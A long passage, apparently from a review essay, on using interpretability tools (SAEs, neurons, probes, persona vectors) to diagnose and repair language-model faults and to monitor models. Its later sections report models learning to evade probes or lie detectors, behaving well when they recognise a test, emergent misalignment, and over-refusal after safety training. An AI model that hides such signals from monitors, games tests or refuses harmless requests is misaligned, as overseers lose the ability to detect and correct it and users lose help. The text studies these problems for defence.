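Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a poor intervention, because steering with a latent affects more than the concept it represents. According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Anthropic's 2024 case study on reducing social biases, *Evaluating feature steering*, found a "sweet spot" of steering strengths, outside which the model's capabilities suffered. It also found that steering changed behaviour it wasn't meant to change, and that there was a mismatch between the contexts in which latents fired and their effects when steered. The benchmark losses that O'Brien and colleagues later found are a more severe example of the damage to capabilities.

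Part of the reason is that latents' directions can overlap. Adding one latent's direction with strength α shifts any other latent's score by about α × c, where c is the cosine similarity between their directions. With α = 10 and c = 0.3, the other latent's score rises by about 3, which may be enough to activate it.

These overlaps can make a latent look better for steering than it is. *Look Before You Steer* measured how much steering each of many refusal-related latents needed to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded latents, which have many close neighbours, generally needed less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength reached −0.55 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but was only about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper suggests that steering a crowded latent also activates its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. The experiments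 didn't measure side effects, so steering a latent that needs little strength may still change many other things.

In June 2026, Duan tried to predict the side effects of steering in advance. The study steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured the consistency and spread of their effects. Consistency is how similar a latent's effect on the output is across texts. Spread is the number of latents at a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan then trained a simple model to predict both from properties such as how crowded a latent's direction is, which other latents fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores.

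Duan tested the predictions on new texts by steering the latents with the best and worst predicted scores. Higher consistency and lower spread are better.

| Model | Consistency, predicted best | Consistency, predicted worst | Spread, predicted best | Spread, predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia, 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68* | 0.71* |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.174* | 0.214* | 0.43 | 0.45 |
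| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.220* | 0.212* | 0.21 | 0.28 |

\* The difference between best and worst was not statistically significant.

The predictions were useful in every model, but they identified latents that were better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Gemma, the difference in spread was very small. The most informative property also varied between models, and with a wider SAE for Llama, the benefit was in consistency instead of spread. An engineer would therefore need to refit the predictor for each model and SAE.

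The steering was also much gentler than an engineer would usually need. Duan used a strength of 1 in the main experiments, whereas Ferrando and colleagues used several hundred on a Gemma model of the same size. In GPT-2, the advantage in spread weakened even at a strength of 2. Changes in other latents measure harm only indirectly, since they don't show whether the model has become worse at maths or started refusing harmless requests. The method could help narrow down a long list of latents, but the steered model's answers would still need testing.

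### Whether more readable SAEs steer better

If labels were a good guide to what latents do, SAEs with more readable latents should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested this with 90 SAEs in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026, first released in 2025). They trained the SAEs on two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen 2.5 model, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well labels predicted when latents fired, and steering with AxBench's method.

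They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation. Ignoring ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs.

The result was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for those with about 50 active latents, and absent among those with 520 or more. The SAEs that Google DeepMind recommends for Gemma 3 are about as sparse as the sparsest group, so interpretability may be a somewhat better guide to steering for them than it is overall. However, the sparsest group contained only 15 SAEs.

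Wang and colleagues then selected latents that, when amplified, greatly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This selection raised the average steering score to about double or more in all three models. Among these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

The study didn't test whether readable latents are better for steering than unreadable ones. Its interpretability score describes a whole SAE, while its second steering score describes only the selected latents. The researchers also kept the best-scoring group for each SAE, which adds some luck to the ranking. The result does show that an engineer shouldn't choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score alone. Readable labels may still help an investigation, mainly by suggesting what to test.

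### Whether neurons are already readable

All of these problems arise because an SAE is a separate network that only approximates the model. Researchers accept these problems because they believe individual neurons are too hard to interpret, usually because of superposition. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that belief.

In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same, retrained it with modern improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. On this view, the original neurons were confusing because of poor architecture rather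 than superposition.

Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B. The audits treated a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparently unrelated jobs were extensions of an original one. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". The percentages depend on how much weak activity the auditor includes and what counts as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

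A companion article in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on a small number of strong activations. AI agents then described what the neurons do, and a language model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. Simulating the strong activations from descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing a neuron.

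The 95% figure comes from distinguishing activating passages from random text, which is easier than distinguishing them from closely related passages. A small average loss can also hide large errors on rare prompts. In a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the researchers had used and proposed tests on jailbreaks, nonsense and other unusual inputs. These tests matter for debugging because failures often occur on prompts that differ from ordinary text.

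If the findings hold on such prompts, neurons would avoid several problems with SAEs, because they need no extra training, don't depend on the choice of SAE, and leave no reconstruction error. But a description of a neuron can still be wrong about its effect, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. The overlap in Ma and colleagues' sycophancy experiments also suggests that even a clearly described neuron may contribute to both good and bad behaviour.

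Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic account of SAEs. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few concepts, which they call atoms, from a large fixed set. They prove that if the activations are varied enough, no other equally economical set of directions can describe them. The proofs are computer-checked. They also predict that larger SAEs will keep the common atoms that smaller SAEs find and add rarer ones. Splitting and absorption should then disappear in a large enough SAE with enough active latents, because it has room for both the general concept and the specific ones.

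They tested this on a Gemini embedding model and a Llama-based one from Nvidia, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. The two largest sizes were also best at detecting word beginnings, places and species, for both general and specific categories.

The 70% figure covers only about 2,900 latents for each model, and common concepts were the most likely to persist, so it is weak evidence about the rare concepts behind an unusual failure. The results may also not hold for the activations engineers use for debugging. Tian and colleagues found that latents became less reliable on average as the Gemma 2 SAEs widened from 65,000 latents to a million. One possible reason, based on Peng and colleagues' theory, is that those SAEs allowed too few active latents for their size. Nobody has tested the theory on the residual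 stream of a chat model.

Peng and colleagues' results don't rule out Goodfire's. A model could have readable neurons and still need an SAE for its residual stream, because many layers of neurons add their outputs to the same limited set of numbers. For debugging, a direct comparison would be more useful than either general claim. Researchers could trace the same jailbreaks in one model with neurons and with SAE latents, then see which explanations better predict the effect of changing the prompt.

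## From a diagnosis to a lasting repair

Steering a model while it runs leaves the fault in its weights, so an operator has to keep steering as long as the model is in use. A lasting repair changes the weights through further training. Engineers can correct the training data, alter the model's activations during training, or reward the model according to an internal signal, though only some of these methods need an SAE.

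| Repair | What the engineer changes | Internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering or adding data | the training examples | none, or SAE latents |
| Penalising latents | the training loss | SAE latents |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | activations during training | SAE latents or principal components |
| Preventative steering | activations during training | a plain direction |
| Feature-based rewards | the reward | probes |

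### Correcting the training data

If the failure came from bad training examples, the engineer can remove them and retrain the model. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes filtering as a direct way to keep a model from picking up an unwanted trait. Filtering should work for the half-translated examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers, and it requires no access to activations.

Filtering can't help when the problem is a lack of good examples. *Qwen-Scope* describes a way to find such gaps. The Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and presented their latents as tools for developing models as well as studying them.

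To find gaps in safety data, the team had a language model rate how relevant each latent's label was to safety training. They then ran existing safety examples through the model and listed the relevant latents that none of the examples activated. For each missing latent, language models wrote a request that matched the label, along with versions disguised in the style of jailbreaks. They also wrote a refusal if the request was harmful, or a helpful answer if it wasn't. The team kept an example only if it activated the intended latent. The resulting set activated 99.74% of the target latents.

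To test the data, they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 50,000 general examples plus different safety data. In the table, safety accuracy is the average of the share of harmful requests that failed and the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Safety examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
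| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 synthetic aimed at missing latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted set of 8,000 examples came close to the accuracy of 120,000 ordinary ones. The whole improvement came from less over-refusal. Harmful requests succeeded slightly more often than with the other two sets of 8,000, so this is better evidence that the targeted set fixes over-refusal than that it defends against jailbreaks. The test prompts and the existing safety examples both came from WildJailbreak, so the results don't show how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

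The team also doesn't report how its method compares with having a generator work from the same list of labels without checking which latents the examples activate. That comparison would help show how much the SAE contributed.

### Penalising latents during fine-tuning

The Qwen team also put latents into the training loss. They wanted to remove code-switching, in which a model suddenly produces words in the wrong language. They first found latents that each responded mainly to one language. The Chinese latent's score, measured before the SAE sets weak scores to zero, rose over the tokens leading up to an unwanted switch to Chinese. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching rarer, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

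They then fine-tuned models with the loss

L = L_text + λ × (sum of max(0, sᵢ − α) over the latents for the unwanted language),

where L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the training text, sᵢ is a latent's score, and α is its usual score on text in the language being written. If α is −1 and the score rises to 2, the penalty is 3. Scores at or below the usual level cost nothing.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut unwanted switches to Chinese from 0.81% of answers to 0.22%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and two competing training methods each reached 0.70%. The method was much more effective against switches to Korean in the larger model, cutting them from 0.43% to 0.07%. Scores on general benchmarks changed by less than 3 points.

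The same approach was unsuitable for another fault, endless repetition. The latents that became more active during this fault also fired when the model repeated a question on request or copied out the options in a multiple-choice test, so penalising them might have damaged those abilities.

So the team used the latents to produce bad examples instead. During reinforcement learning, a model usually writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. Endless repetition is so rare that ordinary training seldom penalizes it. The team steered one of the answers to each prompt towards repetition, so the model regularly had examples of the fault to learn from. Repetition fell to a very low level in three models, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly.

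*Qwen-Scope* first tried steering to produce *good* answers, but steering couldn't supply correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent. These flaws don't matter in a bad example, because the model learns to avoid it. This approach could help with sycophancy, where the same internal mechanisms seem to handle both giving in to pressure and accepting evidence. But *Qwen-Scope* doesn't test it on sycophancy, and it lists monitoring for hallucinations and susceptibility to jailbreaks as future work.

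*BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a penalty to address a more serious problem, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. The method selects SAE latents that can both cause and repair the misalignment when steered, then penalises changes in them relative to the original model during fine-tuning. The paper identifies prolonged fine-tuning as a limitation.

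### Removing a concept while the model trains

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 for cases where the training data teaches something useful and something unwanted together. The engineer uses SAE latents or principal component analysis to find directions for the unwanted concept, then projects those directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning.

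CAFT also removes the unwanted directions from the training signal, which is calculated backwards from the model's errors and indicates how each activation should have been different. Expressing the concept more strongly at that layer doesn't reduce the errors, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. The engineer stops removing the directions when training ends. CAFT can still fail if the chosen directions miss part of the concept, because the model may learn the trait through the part that remains.

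An independent comparison was unfavourable to CAFT. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data with one desired and one undesired trait, then measured how much of each trait the models had learned. In one of their nine set-ups, the answers were in French, which the model was meant to learn, and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, which led to emergent misalignment.

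On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, both described below. With a base model and sycophantic data, none of the three reduced sycophancy. Only the methods Riché and colleagues invented did, and only partially. These methods first train an adapter, a small set of added weights, to display the bad trait. They keep this adapter attached but frozen while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. The exact ranking is uncertain because the researchers were testing their own methods and the confidence intervals were wide.

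### Steering towards the fault during training

Preventative steering pushes the model *towards* the unwanted trait during training. The method comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction itself to fit the data.

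*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. A language model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to show a trait, such as being evil, and once with instructions to show the opposite. Another model checks that the answers follow the instructions. The persona vector v is the difference-in-means vector between the two sets of answers, pointing towards the trait.

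During fine-tuning, the engineer multiplies the vector v by a chosen strength and adds the result to one layer's activations at every token. The engineer removes it after fine-tuning, and no step uses an SAE.

Grant and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on evil answers written entirely in capital letters. A selective defence should stop the model from learning to be evil while still letting it learn to write in capitals. They compared the method with inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in the training prompts and drops that instruction afterwards.

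| Defence during fine-tuning | Evil score, 0 to 100 | Capitalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Both defences removed more than half of the evil answers and about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals. The researchers had chosen the strength of each defence so that both would reduce the use of capitals by about the same amount. Stronger settings almost eliminated the evil answers, but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

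Preventative steering did much better than inoculation prompting when the model already had the fault, which is the usual situation in debugging. A model that started with an evil score of 34.3 ended at 2.1 after more training on evil data with the vector added. With a single inoculation prompt, the score fell by an average of only 8.7 points.

The choice of vector mattered. On evil data without the capitals, adding a random vector of the same length left the model 98% as evil as the undefended one, and adding a sycophancy vector left it 95% as evil. The researchers also measured the training signal along the evil direction. It normally pushed the model towards evil, but adding the evil vector reversed it. Removing the part of the signal along that direction weakened the defence but didn't eliminate it, so the reversal explains only part of the effect.

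The two defences also reduced the other five traits tested, which included sycophancy and hallucination. For sycophancy, though, the simpler method of inoculation with a single fixed prompt was enough, giving an average score of 5.6, compared with 94.1 for a model trained without a defence. The training data in these experiments displayed the traits heavily, so the results are better evidence about preventing a model from learning a fault than about removing the milder sycophancy of an ordinary chatbot.

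*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding one system prompt effectively reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning. According to Riché and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this method also cut emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning, where models had become misaligned by learning to cheat on their tasks.

But inoculation prompting can leave a fault that certain prompts still trigger. In three set-ups, Riché and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass the standard test and still misbehave under prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt. One such prompt told the model that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant. The basic version of their adapter method produced no new triggers of this kind. An engineer who tests a repaired model only with its usual system prompt could miss the problem.

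### Rewarding a model by what its activations show

Factual errors are difficult to train away because checking long answers takes a lot of work. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Goodfire instead trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model with rewards based on activations. They call the activations "features", but they used probes trained on labelled examples to read them, and did not use an SAE.

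The model wrote long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picked out the factual claims and checked them with a web search. The researchers used the results as labels to train one probe that finds claims and another that estimates whether each claim is a hallucination.

When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, trained on Gemini's judgments of earlier attempts, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was

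R = legibility × relevance × probe score,

with the original Gemma model judging the first two. A multiplied reward stops the model from making up for an unreadable correction with a high probe score. The researchers also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, since retracting everything would have been easier.

Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The researchers also generated 256 attempted repairs for each hallucination and selected the best. Selecting with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than selecting with Gemma's own written scores.

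The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which is the result the paper emphasises. Most of that reduction doesn't come from the new weights:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model hallucinating less by itself | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer making the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolving the flagged claims | 13 |

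An operator gets the last two only by keeping the probes running and having the model revise its answers, with 32 attempts at each repair. Out of 100 hallucinated claims, the complete system would leave about 42, and the retrained model alone would leave about 90.

### When the model learns to hide the signal

Any model trained against an internal detector can improve its score either by stopping the behaviour or by continuing it while changing the activations that the detector measures.

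For example, suppose a model's flattery level is h₁ + h₂, the sum of two numbers in its activation, and a detector measures only h₁. An activation of (2, 0) gives a flattery level of 2 and a detector score of 2. Training could move the activation to (0, 0), which reduces both to 0. But it could also move it to (0, 2), which reduces the detector score to 0 and leaves the model just as flattering. If flattery helps the model earn reward elsewhere in training, the second solution has the lower loss. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *The Story So Far*, makes a similar point, that a model can evade a probe by "rotating or dispersing the concept".

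A hidden fault is harder to fix than the original, because the engineer has lost a way of finding it. Some critics therefore call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique" and want to reserve the tools for independent testing. Others think the research is worthwhile because such training might be very useful if researchers can make it safe.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but also to incidental cues, and the researchers could fool it with a response they wrote by hand. A model in training might find similar weaknesses.

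*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) had a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models on pairs of answers, using either a probe or an ordinary text classifier to decide which answer was less toxic. Training with the classifier reduced the toxicity rate slightly more, to 0.11 compared with 0.14 to 0.15 with probes, but it also damaged probes' ability to detect toxicity more than training with probes did. After classifier training, the AUC fell to 0.866 for probes not used in training, and even newly trained probes reached only 0.770. Keeping interpretability out of training therefore doesn't guarantee that a fault will stay detectable.

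This may be partly because the probe only ranked finished answers in that experiment, so training put no direct pressure on the activations it read. The Qwen team's penalty is riskier in this respect because the loss depends directly on the latents' scores. However, the team judged the result by counting answers in the wrong language, so a model that had learned to lower those scores while still answering in the wrong language would have failed the test.

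Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the text written by the model in training, so that model couldn't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. It could do so only by writing different text, which the researchers checked with Gemini. They conclude that learning to repair claims was easier than fooling the probes in this case, but acknowledge that this could change with more training. The probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, which suggests that the relevant signal was still present after training.

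An engineer who has to train a model against a detector can keep a second detector, built from different examples, entirely out of the training process. If the first stops firing while the second still fires, the model has probably learned to evade the first. Even if both stop firing, that is weaker evidence of a repair than a change in the model's answers.

### Internal monitors at the laboratories

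Laboratories increasingly want internal monitors for faults that nobody has managed to remove through training. Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. The team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's reasoning and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

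One reason for the change is that what models write is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have been involved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems, and investigators want to know why the models acted as they did.

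According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools aren't reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used natural language autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it never said so. This makes any repair harder to evaluate, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

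Lindsey is also cautious about training as a remedy, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A monitor can catch failures that the repair didn't reach, but it doesn't fix them.

### When to call a failure fixed

An engineer has good grounds to call a failure fixed if the repair meets four conditions:

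1. The failure becomes rarer on new cases, including kinds of prompt or attack that played no part in the repair.
2. The model keeps its ordinary abilities and still helps with legitimate requests.
3. The opposite error doesn't appear, such as rejecting valid corrections or withholding known facts.
4. A simpler fix, such as a prompt or better training data, doesn't work as well.

For the first condition, the new cases should include prompts that resemble the training context, because inoculation prompting can leave hidden triggers.

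The Goodfire system is a good repair to judge by these conditions because its evaluation was unusually thorough.

| Condition | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer on new cases | 58% fewer hallucinations with the complete system, 10% fewer from retraining alone, in long factual answers | partly |
| Abilities and helpfulness survive | MMLU fell by 2 points and nine other benchmarks moved by at most 1; a blind comparison preferred the new answers 50.9% of the time | mostly |
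| No opposite error | 63.4 claims per answer after retraining, 63.6 before; effect on correct claims unclear | partly |
| No simpler fix does as well | the untrained model with the same monitor achieved a reduction of about 31% | yes for the complete system, no for the retrained model alone |

The tests used the same kind of question as the training, so they don't show whether the model also became more faithful to supplied documents or less likely to invent details about obscure people. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so some of its mistakes could have counted as successes, although the researchers audited its judgments by hand.

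Judging by the number of claims it made, the retrained model didn't avoid errors by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, and about 15% of the claims the monitor flagged were supported. If the model retracted some of those, the user lost correct information, and the hallucination rate wouldn't reflect that loss. The monitor also missed 44% of hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught.

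The last condition most clearly separates the effect of the repair from that of the monitor. Adding the monitor to the original Gemma model, without retraining, removed about three times as many hallucinations as the new weights did alone. Training still improved the complete system, and an operator who has the resources to run it has a strong reason to. But someone who downloaded only the retrained model would still see about nine tenths as many errors as with the original.
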